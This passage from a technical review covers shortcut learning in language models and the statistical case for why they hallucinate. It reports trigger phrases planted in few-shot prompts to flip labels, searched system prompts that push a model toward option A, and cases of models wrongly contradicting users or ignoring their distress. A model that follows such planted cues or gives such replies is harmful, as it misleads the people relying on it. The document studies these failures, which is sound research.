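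| "Always", "all" or "every" in premise, "never", "none" or "no" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.01 | −7.4 | Neither |

The strength of a link in the data is a poor guide to how much the model's output depends on it. In the last row, BERT's average shift is about as large as for several confirmed features, but only 27 distinct examples survived the editing. Ravuru and Srivastava estimate that a test of that size would detect such an effect about a third of the time. The result therefore leaves open whether BERT relies on this feature.

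### When an edit changes too much or too little

An edit can accidentally change the right answer, for instance by turning a contradiction into a neutral pair. Even a perfect model should then lower its probability for contradiction, and this would look like reliance on the artefact. A person checked 50 of the accepted NLI edits and found that five had changed the right answer, through changes such as weakening "never" to "rarely". If one edit in ten changed the label, and a competent model's probability for the old label fell from 90% to 10% on those edits, the average shift would be −8 points, as large as the shift for negation, even if the model used no shortcut.

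The actual error is probably smaller, because the five cases were borderline and all would have passed under a more lenient count. Ravuru and Srivastava also ran BERT and RoBERTa on the same edits, and RoBERTa's average shift stayed under 3 points on three of the features that affected BERT. If the edits had changed the correct labels, both models' predictions should have shifted. This comparison supports the three BERT-only results more strongly than it supports the other six, which have no unaffected model as a control.

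The Nepal example shows the opposite fault, because the rule for negation does not list "cannot" and UNMASK counts the negation as removed when the sentence still has one. The edit therefore tests only a list of words and may understate the effect of negation in general. It also removed four of the ten patterns at once, and UNMASK attributes the shift to each of them, so Ravuru and Srivastava treat a shift as an upper bound on what any one feature contributes. The largest shifts in the table need similar caution, since removing the overlap between two sentences that share many words takes heavy rewriting, and the new wording may be harder in other ways. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026), which uses edits to reduce reliance on shortcuts, also depends on an accurate editor and on knowing the shortcut beforehand.

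*Belief-Sim* (2026), which uses language models to simulate how different groups respond to misinformation, reports the flip rate, the share of examples whose predicted label changes after the edit. It was near zero for most of the models tested and 11% for one fully fine-tuned Qwen model. A model with a low flip rate may still rely on the artefact to some extent, because a fall in the label's probability from 90% to 75% would not count as a flip.

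### Sentiment, toxic comments and debiasing

Ravuru and Srivastava also tried UNMASK on film reviews, where they expected it to find nothing. The search produced words such as "stupid" and "superb", with average odds ratios of about 5. Thirteen of the twenty patterns occurred often enough to test on BERT, and the tests confirmed none of them. The average shift was −0.3 points on SST-2, a set of short review sentences, and −0.7 on the longer IMDB reviews. Ravuru and Srivastava consider this a success because sentiment words express what the task measures.

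A simpler possible explanation is that other negative wording in the review is enough for the model, since an edit that keeps a negative review negative has to leave or supply some. The null result shows that BERT does not need these particular words to make its predictions, but it may still use them. The result also does not show that UNMASK can distinguish a legitimate feature from a spurious one.

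The results on CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled as toxic or not, strengthen that last doubt. UNMASK confirmed all ten candidate features for both models. Removing religious words lowered BERT's probability of "toxic" by about 43 points, which is worrying because mentioning a religion is not an insult. Removing derogatory words such as "idiot" lowered it by about 67 points, but insults are part of what makes a comment toxic. The edits measure how much the model relies on each kind of word, and a person still has to decide whether that reliance is wrong.

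The rules can also help repair a model, because they sort the training data into groups such as "toxic and mentions religion". Ravuru and Srivastava used equal-sized groups to retrain only the model's last layer, a method covered in the next section. Worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among 16 combinations of label and identity (for example, non-toxic comments that mention Muslims), rose from 59.0% to 71.8% for BERT and from 55.7% to 72.1% for RoBERTa. An earlier study had reached 70.1% with groups that people had labelled by hand, so the automatic rules did about as well as hand labelling.

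The method that performed best on HANS trains the main model together with a small model that receives only the shortcut features, so that learning those features helps the main model less. It raised BERT's overall accuracy by 12.58 points, from 52.4% to 65.0%, which is still not far above the 50% expected from guessing. RoBERTa gained 4.1 points, from 74.5% to 78.6%.

The best repair differed between the two kinds of test, so reducing a model's reliance on an artefact as measured by one test does not guarantee better results on another. Retraining the last layer reduced BERT's average shift on the edited NLI examples by 62%, but produced no real gain on HANS. A simpler version of the two-model method reduced the average shift by only 52%, but raised the HANS score to 63.8%.

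### Crossed templates

When two features always occur together in training, a researcher can separate their effects by testing the model on new combinations of them. Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) used this approach in *Learning the Wrong Lessons* to test whether language models tie a prompt's grammar to its subject area. A model that has learned to treat a certain sentence pattern as a sign of geography may give a geographical answer to any question in that pattern.

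Shaib and colleagues built a training set from Wikipedia facts in which each kind of fact has its own grammatical template, a fixed sequence of parts of speech. A country fact reads "Paris is generally understood to have a fundamental association with France", while a fact about an artistic genre uses a different template, with the phrase "evidently shares an established relationship". They fine-tuned OLMo-2, an open family of models, on 21,606 such examples. They then tested the models on the pairings of fact and template used in training (in-domain) and on crossed pairings, such as a country fact in the genre template (cross-domain).

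Each test used five types of prompt. The examples below are simplified versions about Paris, and the scores are for the largest model, which has 13 billion parameters.

| Prompt type | Example | In-domain accuracy | Cross-domain accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact: wording from training | "Where is Paris located?" | 0.94 | 0.40 |
| Synonym: same grammar and meaning | "Whereabouts is Paris situated?" | 0.93 | 0.42 |
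| Antonym: same grammar, wrong meaning | "Where is Paris undefined?" | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Disfluent: same grammar, random words | "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| Paraphrase: new grammar, same meaning | "Can you tell me where to find Paris?" | 0.84 | 0.50 |

Crossing the templates cut accuracy on exact prompts by more than half, though the facts had not changed. Larger size did not prevent the drop, since the model with 1 billion parameters fell from 0.93 to 0.42. Antonyms did not lower accuracy in-domain, so the words meant to state the relation had little influence. The most striking example, in which a model answered a nonsense question about Paris with "France", isn't typical. Disfluent prompts had the lowest scores in the experiment, so grammar alone was not enough.

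The wording of the training sentences limits what this experiment shows. Shaib and colleagues kept it neutral to avoid hinting at the subject. But a "fundamental association" with Paris could be a country, a continent or a river, so grammar was the clearest sign of which answer was expected. A model trained this way has some reason to expect a genre when it sees the genre template. The experiment establishes that models can learn the link between grammar and subject, but it is weaker evidence that grammar would override the meaning of a clearly worded question.

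Shaib and colleagues adapted the test for models that are already trained, using instructions from FlanV2, a public collection of tasks. They count a combination of template and input as in-domain if the model answers correctly with the original wording, and as cross-domain if it does not. When instructions for classifying the sentiment of tweets were reworded with synonyms, OLMo-2-7B scored 0.85 in-domain and 0.48 cross-domain, and GPT-4o scored 0.69 and 0.36. Some of this drop comes from the definition, because a model that gets one wording wrong will often get a close synonym wrong too, whatever the cause.

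Shaib and colleagues' criteria for reliance on grammar also require high in-domain scores on antonym and disfluent prompts. OLMo-2-7B scored only 0.46 and 0.15 on these, which fits reliance on familiar words at least as well as reliance on grammar. It was also the only tested model known to have trained on these tasks, so the researchers describe the results for GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick as speculative. They did not test reasoning models.

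### Memorised facts and unnatural inputs

A model that answers "France" to a garbled question about Paris may only be associating the two names. Shaib and colleagues try to distinguish this from a grammatical shortcut by comparing scores across prompt types and domains. If the model has memorised a pair of names, its accuracy should be high for every prompt type in both domains. If it has memorised a prompt, it should succeed only with the exact wording. If it relies on grammar, its accuracy should be high in-domain, even when the prompt has the wrong meaning, and drop sharply when templates are crossed between domains. On an NLI task, Llama 4 Maverick's scores hardly changed between domains, which they attribute to memorisation, though ordinary competence at the task could also explain some of that stability.

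Broken inputs are also a problem because they have no agreed right answer. On the same NLI task, GPT-4o scored 0.89 with disfluent instructions and 0.44 with synonyms. The premise and hypothesis were still there, so the model could have worked out the task from them. That would be sensible, even though success on a meaningless instruction counts as a warning sign in this test.

*Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) tested models on NLI examples with all the nouns or all the verbs deleted. Without nouns, GPT-4o kept 56% of its above-chance accuracy on MultiNLI, DeepSeek-V4-Pro kept 49% and Mistral Large 3 kept 36%. A RoBERTa model fine-tuned on the dataset kept 72%. Success on such inputs could come from artefacts, memory of the test items or the remaining words.

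Failure is also ambiguous, because damaged inputs can push a model towards one answer. In one case, removing the nouns raised the most common label's share of the answers from 38% to 65%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro kept only 22% of its above-chance performance by raw accuracy, but 49% after correcting for its general preference among the labels. The raw score would have greatly exaggerated how much the model relied on the nouns.

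### Shortcuts that come from the prompt

A model can also pick up a shortcut from its prompt, without further training. In *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023) gave models a few labelled reviews and a new review to classify. They added a trigger, either a common word or the sentence "This is a shortcut.", to the end of every example with one label. They then added the same trigger to test reviews with the other label. A model that had learned to follow the trigger would misclassify these test reviews.

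OPT-13B, a model from 2022, normally classified 96.0% of SST-2's review sentences correctly. Its accuracy fell to 75.4% with the trigger word and 62.3% with the trigger sentence. When Tang and colleagues put the trigger only in the prompt's examples, OPT-13B's accuracy fell by less than 4 points. When they put it only in the test reviews, every model's accuracy changed by less than 4 points. The trigger itself therefore had little effect, and the large drops came from its link with a label.

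They concluded that larger models are more prone to such shortcuts. On SST-2 the largest OPT model did lose the most, but on product reviews the trigger sentence lowered OPT-2.7B's score by 59 points and OPT-13B's by 35. These models are also far behind current ones, so the experiment is now more useful as a method than as a measurement. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) applied a similar idea to agents trained by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. A cue that had accompanied search tasks in training made the agents run needless searches on maths problems. The effect was clear when the cue matched the task in at least 80% of training examples and had largely vanished at 70%.

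Irrelevant text can change a model's answers even when the prompt contains no examples to learn from. In *Spurious Prompts*, Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026) searched for system prompts (general instructions placed before the user's question) that had nothing to do with the task. A language model wrote prompts about personas, rituals or styles, and a filter rejected any containing words related to the task. The search kept the prompts that gave the highest accuracy, varied them and tested them again. Across seven benchmarks, Qwen3.5-27B averaged 73.2% with the resulting prompts, compared with 60.1% with the best general-purpose prompt and 68.0% with prompts that another program had optimised for each task. The advantage was much less consistent for the three smaller models.

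The same search could also find prompts that push a model towards a particular answer. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, one group of prompts made Qwen3.5-27B choose option A 99.7% of the time, compared with 92.2% for a direct order to pick the first answer. These prompts were partly relevant to the task, because Batorski and colleagues had asked for themes of being first. Prompts also transferred poorly between subjects. OLMo-3-7B scored only 14% on school maths problems with prompts found for medical questions, compared with 90% with prompts found for maths.

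These results show that the outputs depend on the prompt, but they do not identify a shortcut from the training data. Batorski and colleagues also replaced the stories with gibberish, keeping only the few English words needed to specify the answer format. Qwen3.5-27B's accuracy on GPQA was 55.2%, about the same as the 54.4% with readable prompts. The stories therefore did not cause the improvement in accuracy, much of which may have come from the formatting instructions. Gibberish was much worse at steering the model to option A, which it chose only 57% of the time, so the content of the prompts did matter for steering.

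## Why models learn shortcuts and how reliance is reduced

*Overcoming Spurious Correlations in NLP* (He, 2022) illustrates shortcuts with film reviews in which the favourable ones end in an exclamation mark. Suppose a developer trains a classifier on 1,000 reviews, half of them favourable, and the punctuation predicts the label correctly in 950 and wrongly in the other 50. The meaning of a review always gives the right label but is much harder to learn. A rule that checks only the punctuation scores 95% on the training data, so learning to read the reviews can add at most 5 percentage points.

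Training adjusts the model in small steps that reduce a loss, usually −log p, where p is the model's probability for the correct label. Each example pushes on the model with a strength of 1 − p, so an example the model already gets right with confidence has little effect. The table shows the total push towards using the meaning, before training (when p is 0.5 for every review) and after the model has learned to give 95% probability to whichever label the punctuation suggests.

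| | 950 ordinary reviews | 50 exceptions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Before training** | 950 × 0.5 = 475 | 50 × 0.5 = 25 | 500 |
| **After learning the cue** | 950 × 0.05 = 47.5 | 50 × 0.95 = 47.5 | 95 |

At the start, the push towards the punctuation is 475 − 25 = 450, slightly less than the push towards the meaning. The model therefore learns the punctuation first only if it is simpler than the meaning. Once the model has learned the punctuation, the push towards the meaning falls by four fifths. Half of the remaining push comes from the 50 exceptions, which are the only reviews the model still gets wrong.

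### Simple features and starved gradients

Neural networks tend to learn simple features first, a tendency called simplicity bias. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) tested the strength of this bias on images that showed either a handwritten 0 above a car or a handwritten 1 above a truck. The digit or the vehicle alone was enough to determine the label. When they shuffled the digits among the test images, the trained networks did no better than guessing, but shuffling the vehicles made almost no difference. On artificial data, networks relied only on the simplest feature even when it allowed about 95% accuracy at most and each of the harder features allowed 100%.

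The shrinking push in the table is an example of gradient starvation, a term from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018). *Gradient Starvation* (2020) defines it formally. Let sᵢ be the strength of feature i in the training data, and let zⱼ* be how strongly the trained model responds to feature j. Feature i starves feature j if

dzⱼ* / d(sᵢ²) < 0

Making feature i stronger makes the model less responsive to feature j. The paper proves this when j is the weaker feature and the same examples contain both. The proof covers two-class tasks and very wide networks, whose outputs change almost linearly with their parameters. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) gives a related proof for a task in which two features predict the label only together.

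A starved feature may still be present inside the model. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained a network to tell water birds from land birds, using pictures whose background matched the bird 95% of the time. On the worst combination of bird and background, it scored 73.8%. The same network scored 93.7% when they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, so it had learned to recognise the birds but was giving the background too much weight. Its earlier training on other photographs may have helped, but networks without it gave similar results on stacked images like those of Shah and colleagues. The main exception was when a very simple cue matched the label every time and competed with a much harder feature.

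### Memorising the exceptions

With enough training, the remaining push in the review example could still teach the model to read. But a large network can instead keep using the punctuation and memorise the 50 exceptions. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) reports this pattern in networks that classified celebrities' hair as blond or not. Blond men made up about 1% of the training photos. The researchers gave rare groups extra weight in training, yet the error rate on the worst group rose from 25.6% for the smallest network to over 60% for the largest ones, which had fitted every training photo. The average error fell as the networks grew.

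One explanation is that training favours the solution that requires the least memorising. A model that uses the punctuation has to memorise the 50 reviews that don't fit the cue. If the meaning were hard to detect, and a rule based on it misjudged one training review in ten, a model that used the meaning would have to memorise 100. Making a model larger should therefore do harm when the cue fits most examples and is easier to detect than the real feature. In simulations, larger models did worse on the worst group only when both conditions held.

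### Pretraining and larger models

Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, found that larger language models relied less on shortcuts on HANS, the challenge set on which word overlap is misleading. This is the opposite of what those image experiments might suggest. After fine-tuning on MultiNLI, a BERT model without pretraining scored 49.9%, which is chance level. The standard pretrained BERT scored 62.5%, a larger BERT 71.4%, and the large version of RoBERTa, which was pretrained on ten times as much text, 77.1%.

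The improvement depends on relatively few counterexamples in the fine-tuning data. Among MultiNLI's roughly 393,000 training pairs, Tu and colleagues found 727 in which the premise contains every word of the hypothesis but does not entail it (McCoy and colleagues had counted 261). They removed these first, then other non-entailment pairs in order of decreasing overlap. With 6.4% of the training data removed, most of the pretrained models scored close to chance on HANS. Removing the same number of random pairs did not hurt performance. Since 6.4% is about 25,000 pairs, the models must also have been learning from many pairs with only partial overlap.

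Pretraining therefore seems to help a model learn more from rare examples, but it does not supply the missing rule. Some rules also need more examples than others. A dataset of paired questions from Quora contains 247 pairs that use the same words with different meanings, such as "Are all dogs smart or can some be dumb?" and the same question with "smart" and "dumb" swapped. On a challenge set of such pairs, pretrained BERT scored 36.1%, while the version without pretraining scored 40.6%. Training time also matters. Accuracy on ordinary MultiNLI pairs levelled off after about three passes through the data, but accuracy on HANS rose until about the tenth. A developer who stops training when the ordinary score levels off will miss much of that gain.

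Recent work on larger models has not settled whether size reduces reliance on shortcuts. Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, planted cues in 10% or 90% of the training data for Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters. In one task, the correct answers contained an irrelevant date. Raising the share to 90% often lowered accuracy, but sometimes had no effect or improved it. The larger models may have been more robust, though the researchers call this inconclusive.

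Commercial models still have this problem despite their size. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Haiku 4.5 "Is 5+8=13?", and it replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5+8=13. They attribute such errors to post-training, in which developers combine many datasets, each meant to teach one behaviour. If most questions of a certain form come from a dataset about correcting users, a model may learn to correct anyone who uses that form.

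To find more cases, Murray and colleagues had a language model write prompts from random combinations of attributes, such as "the query is in Russian", and a second model score the replies. The search then reused the attributes that had produced the worst replies. Of the 75 prompts selected for each model, 52% made Haiku 4.5 wrongly contradict the user, compared with 39% for Sonnet 4.5 and 9% for Opus 4.5, the largest of the three. But in a search for replies that ignored a user's distress, Haiku had the lowest rate (12%) and Sonnet the highest (91%). These rates come from a deliberate search for errors and don't show how often users encounter them. The three models have since been replaced. For Tülu 3, a model with public training data, the researchers could often trace such errors to specific patterns in that data. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) found similar reliance in 15 models that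 handle both images and text. Fine-tuning these models on artificial examples helped with new cues but lowered overall performance.

### Changing the training data

The choice of repair depends largely on what the developer knows about the cue. If the developer knows what the cue is, the simplest repair is to discard examples until it no longer predicts the label. In the review example, this means keeping the 50 exceptions and 50 ordinary reviews and discarding the other 900. Sagawa and colleagues balanced their celebrity photos this way, keeping only 3.4% of them. A large network trained on the remainder had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the best network trained on all the photos with extra weight for rare groups. Extra weight does little for a large network because the network can memorise the rare examples regardless of their weight. Discarding ordinary examples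 works better because it removes the advantage of relying on the cue.

Balancing training data is less effective when the cue is also part of the task. In one experiment, RoBERTa learned from NLI pairs with high word overlap, selected so that overlap did not predict the label. The model still did poorly on pairs with low overlap, because recognising entailment there requires knowledge that the training pairs did not teach. Balancing worked better for an irrelevant cue, a pair of exclamation marks added to the neutral examples.

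To create counterfactually augmented data, people make a small edit to each example that changes its label, for instance by calling a film "thoroughly mind-numbing" instead of "thoroughly captivating". The model trains on both versions. The words that stay the same then go with both labels, so the model should learn to ignore them, without anyone having to list the cues. But the edits take work to write, and the writers' habits can add to the patterns in the data. In one NLI dataset that He examined, 52% of the original examples with a negation word were contradictions, compared with 66% of the edited ones. Adding "not" is an easy way to create a contradiction, so the edits had strengthened the link between negation words and contradiction. More varied kinds of edit gave better results on other data, even with the same number of examples.

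### Changing the training objective

A developer who wants to keep all the data can instead train the main model to learn what the cue does not explain. The developer first trains a bias-only model on just the suspect features and then freezes it. During training, the two models' probabilities are multiplied:

p(y | x) ∝ p_bias(y | x) × p_main(y | x)

In the review example, the bias-only model gives 95% probability to the label that the punctuation suggests. The ordinary reviews then push the main model towards relying on the punctuation with a total strength of 950 × 0.05 = 47.5, and the exceptions push it away with a total strength of 50 × 0.95 = 47.5. These cancel, but both sets of reviews still push the model towards using the meaning. After training, the developer discards the bias-only model.

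In He's results, this method with hand-picked overlap features lowered BERT's accuracy on MultiNLI from 84.5% to 81.7%. On the HANS pairs without entailment, it raised the F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, from 36.4 to 57.7. The score reached only 48.1 when the bias-only model used just the hypothesis, so the method worked better when the cue was known more precisely.

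In *Don't Take the Premise for Granted*, Belinkov, Poliak and colleagues (2019) trained their main model against a hypothesis-only classifier. The model learned to represent the hypothesis in a way that made the classifier less accurate. After training on SNLI, it did better than an ordinary model on 9 of 12 other datasets, but only one gain exceeded 2 points. Accuracy on SNLI fell by up to 2.3 points. It also fell by 1.75 points on the subset of SNLI meant to have fewer artefacts, where the method should have helped.

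Another approach is to change how the loss combines the examples. Ordinary training minimises the average over all of them. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, divide the training data into groups, one for each combination of label and cue, and minimise the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

θ̂ = argmin_θ max_g (1/n_g) Σ_{i in g} ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ)

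Here θ stands for the model's parameters, n_g for the number of examples in group g, and ℓ for the loss on one example. This method is called group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO. In the review example, a model that relies on the punctuation has an average loss of about 0.2, compared with 0.69 for a model that always answers 50–50. But its loss on the exceptions is 3.0, so it does much worse than the 50–50 model by the worst-group measure.

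The researchers divided the MultiNLI examples into six groups by their three labels and by whether they contained a negation word. The smallest group, entailment with a negation, had 1,521 of the 206,175 training examples. Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 66.0% to 77.7% and lowered average accuracy from 82.8% to 81.4%, but this required stopping training early. When training continued until BERT fitted nearly every example, there was almost no loss left to reduce in any group, and worst-group accuracy was only 66.4%. Tu and colleagues found that longer training helps, but they used the ordinary loss and tested on HANS, so their finding does not necessarily contradict this one. Developers have to check the stopping point on examples where the cue fails.

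Group DRO needs a group label for every training example. Just Train Twice avoids this by training one model, then training a second with more weight on the examples the first got wrong, which it treats as likely exceptions. It still needs group labels on a smaller validation set to choose its settings. Kirichenko and colleagues compared these methods with their own, which retrains only the model's last layer. Each pair of figures gives worst-group accuracy and then average accuracy.

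| Method | Group labels needed | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 65.9% / 82.8% | 55.6% / 92.1% |
| Just Train Twice | Validation data | 72.6% / 78.6% | 69.3% / 91.1% |
| Group DRO | Training and validation data | 77.7% / 81.4% | 69.9% / 88.9% |
| Last-layer retraining | Validation data | 74.7% / 82.1% | 70.1% / 87.2% |

Every repair lowered average accuracy. Some loss is expected, because a cue that also holds in the test data improves accuracy on that data. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves such a trade-off for a simple class of models. Discarding data to balance the groups gave a worst-group accuracy of only 68.9% on MultiNLI, so this method did not produce the large gain it had produced on celebrity photos.

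### Repairing a trained model

In last-layer retraining, the developer keeps all of a trained model except its final layer, which turns the model's internal features into a label. The developer then trains a new final layer on a small dataset with equal numbers of examples from each group. This takes minutes, but it can only reweight features that have reached the last layer. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) found in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* that networks sometimes discard useful features before the last layer, and that using features from all layers improved worst-group accuracy.

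Fine-tuning can also distort the features themselves. In *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis*, Chew, Lin and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned RoBERTa on Amazon reviews in which "book" appeared only in favourable reviews and "movie" only in unfavourable ones. Before fine-tuning, the words closest to "movie" in the model's representations included "film" and "music". Afterwards they included "disappointing" and "flawed". Accuracy was 95.7% on reviews with the same pattern and 53.3% on reviews without it. Retraining the last layer on unbiased reviews raised accuracy on reviews without the pattern to 88.9%. A penalty for moving the parameters away from their pretrained values raised it to 91.3% and required neither unbiased reviews nor knowledge of the cue. The penalty works only if the pretrained model does not already contain the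 unwanted association.

Sun and Troitskii (2026), in *Shortcuts in the Tail*, move a fine-tuned model partway back towards its pretrained version after training. They subtract the pretrained parameters from the fine-tuned ones, break the difference into components and keep only the largest. On CivilComments, this reduced the gap between groups by up to a factor of five without using group labels, and lowered accuracy by less than 2 points. They describe the evidence as preliminary.

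Other methods correct the model while it runs, without changing its parameters. In activation steering, the developer compares the model's internal activations on pairs of contrasting prompts and adds the average difference to the activations in later runs. Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026), in *Trajectory-Guided Steering*, tested this on hospital discharge summaries, using Llama 3.1 8B. They asked the model whether each patient had one of 16 diseases for which they consider gender irrelevant to the diagnosis. Changing one gender word altered 25.1% of its answers, and 53.5% of those about hypertension. Standard activation steering corrected 2.0% of the model's errors and made 0.3% of its correct answers wrong, a net gain of only three correct answers. A version that steers only when a trained detector finds signs of bias had a net gain of 19.

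The researchers' own method leaves the activations unchanged and compares the answer the model favours at an early layer with the one it favours at the last. If both are the same and the preference has grown clearly stronger, the method raises that answer's score. If an early "yes" has not grown much stronger, it lowers the score for "yes". Otherwise it changes nothing. On the data used for the other two methods, this corrected 17.7% of errors and made 1.2% of correct answers wrong, a net gain of 146 correct answers. The developer doesn't need to know the cue but has to tune the method's strength for each model. The share of answers that changed with the gender word fell only to 21.5%, and it rose for two diseases. All the models tested had 7 or 8 billion parameters.

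### Whether removing one shortcut exposes another

*Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (2024), a survey, cites a finding by Li and colleagues that reducing one shortcut makes models depend more on others, which they called the Whac-a-Mole effect. If this effect were general, the gains in the table might only mean that errors had moved to groups nobody had measured.

Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, analyses the problem in a linear model. Each feature adds its strength to the score for the correct label when it agrees with that label and subtracts it otherwise, and the model is right when the score is above zero. Suppose a review's meaning has a strength of 3, an exclamation mark 4 and a famous director's name 2, and the exclamation mark and the name both suggest a favourable review. The table gives the score for the correct label of two unfavourable reviews.

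| Unfavourable review | Both cues in use | Director cue removed | Exclamation cue removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclamation mark, no famous director | 3 − 4 + 2 = 1 | 3 − 4 = −1 | 3 + 2 = 5 |
| Exclamation mark and famous director | 3 − 4 − 2 = −3 | 3 − 4 = −1 | 3 − 2 = 1 |

Removing the director cue makes the model wrong about the first review, because that cue had been offsetting the misleading exclamation mark. The model relies on punctuation no more than it did before. It also gets closer to being right about the second review, which is the worst case. Alavi proves that in this model worst-group accuracy never falls as a repair covers more cues, although individual groups can get worse. The repair doesn't have to remove every cue, because once the exclamation mark is gone, the meaning outweighs what is left and the model gets both reviews right.

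Image classifiers with planted cues behaved as the theory predicts, but the proof assumes that the cues are independent of one another and that the repair removes each one completely. Faulty edits are also a risk for repairs that train on edited examples. If the real feature is right 95% of the time and one remaining cue is right 90% of the time, Alavi's formula allows fewer than 5.6% of the edits to change the correct answer unnoticed. In the hand-checked sample of UNMASK's NLI edits, one in ten changed the correct answer.

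The guarantee also requires measuring every combination of cues, which benchmarks do not do. The worst-group figures for MultiNLI cover only negation, so the gain from 66% to 78% applies to the six groups tested and does not show whether the model relies less on word overlap. Even for a single cue, the result depends on which examples represent it. On sentence pairs with high word overlap but no entailment, RoBERTa's large version scored 56.2% when the pairs came from HANS and 93.6% when they came from MultiNLI.

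## Why models state things they have no support for

A model can learn a shortcut only if its training data contains a pattern. Models also make confident errors about facts that follow no pattern, such as the birthdays and dissertation titles that chatbots invented for Adam Kalai. In a paper published in *Nature* in April 2026, Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining produces models that invent facts they haven't learned, and that later training doesn't remove this tendency because the usual benchmarks reward guessing. They count only false statements as hallucinations.

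### From generating statements to classifying them

The aim is to show that a model would hallucinate even if its training text contained no errors, so the argument starts from error-free text. Errors in real training data would make the problem worse. Kalai and colleagues divide all plausible statements into a valid set V, which includes "I don't know", and an erroneous set E. The model's error rate, err, is the probability that a statement it generates belongs to E.

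A model that assigns probabilities to statements can also serve as a classifier. Suppose an examiner builds a test by tossing a coin for each item. On heads, the examiner draws a valid statement from the same source as the training text. On tails, the examiner picks one of the false statements at random. The classifier labels a statement "valid" if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of false statements, and "error" otherwise. Its misclassification rate is err_iiv, where "iiv" stands for "is it valid". Theorem 1 of the paper links the two rates:

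err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The factor of 2 comes from comparing how often a false statement appears in the test and in the model's output. The classifier accepts a false statement only if the model generates it with probability above 1/|E|. The examiner picks that statement with probability 1/(2|E|), so it is at least twice as common in the model's output as in the test.

The classifier can also reject true statements. If the rejected true statements make up 30% of the training text, they make up 15% of the test. A calibrated model then also gives a total probability of about 30% to all statements at or below the cut-off. Very little of this can go to true statements, because at most |V| of them are in that group and each gets at most 1/|E|. Nearly all of the 30% therefore goes to false statements, which is again twice the rejected statements' share of the test.

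The correction |V|/|E|, the number of valid replies divided by the number of false ones, allows for the small effect of true statements. A question about someone's birthday has two valid replies, the true date and "I don't know", and 364 false ones, so the correction is 2/364, or about half a percentage point.

The other correction, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the shares of the training text and of the model's output that lie above the cut-off. Pretraining tends to make it small. Suppose the statements above the cut-off make up 70% of the training text but only 60% of the output. Raising all their probabilities by a common factor would then reduce the training loss, so a model flexible enough to make this adjustment has not reached a minimum. Kalai and colleagues show that the size of the loss's slope with respect to that factor equals δ, so δ is zero at a minimum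 of the loss.

A model can avoid hallucinating by being miscalibrated. *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them*, Horokh and Rizzo's (2026) notes on a lecture by Kalai, checks the theorem on a model that answers "I don't know" to everything. Suppose this phrase makes up 10% of the training text. The classifier accepts the phrase and rejects every other statement, so it gets 45% of the test wrong, and doubling that gives 90%. But δ is also 90%, because the phrase makes up all of the output but only 10% of the training text. The two cancel, which is consistent with the model's error rate of zero. Kalai and colleagues therefore expect a well-aligned model to be poorly calibrated in this sense. The theorem applies to the pretrained model, before developers train it to abstain.

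### Birthdays and other facts without a pattern

Theorem 1 is useful because researchers already understand why classifiers fail. Kalai and colleagues illustrate this with three kinds of statement.

| | Valid example | Erroneous example | Can a model tell them apart? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Spelling** | "Greetings. How can I help?" | "Greatings. How kan eye help?" | Yes, because spelling follows regular patterns |
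| **Counting letters** | "There is 1 N in PIANO" | "There are 3 Ls in SPELL" | Often not, because the model processes tokens and not letters |
| **Birthdays** | "Mia Holdner's birthday is 4/1" | "Colin Merivale's birthday is 8/29" | Only if the date was in the training text |

If a birthday never appeared in training, the model has no way to tell the true date from the 364 false ones. Kalai and colleagues prove this by supposing that someone chooses the true date at random after training has ended. The model cannot depend on a date that nobody has chosen yet, so a classifier that uses the model to judge whether answers are correct gets half of these items wrong on average. The model's overall error rate is at least about twice the classifier's, so it is at least about as high as the share of questions whose answers the model never saw.

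We can use the facts that appear only once in a dataset to estimate how often missing facts will come up. Suppose the training text mentions birthdays 1,000 times, and 200 of these are the only mention of that person's birthday. If someone deleted one mention at random, there would be a 20% chance that the remaining text didn't include that birthday. The next mention from the same source should therefore have about a 20% chance of giving a birthday that isn't in the training text. This is the Good–Turing estimate, which statisticians have used since the 1950s. Even if the model has memorised all 200 of the birthdays it saw once, they indicate how often it will meet birthdays it never saw.

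Theorem 3 puts this into a formula. With sr as the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once, N as the number of examples and |E_c| as the number of wrong answers to question c, the following holds with a probability of at least 99%:

err ≥ sr − 2 / min |E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N) / √N − δ

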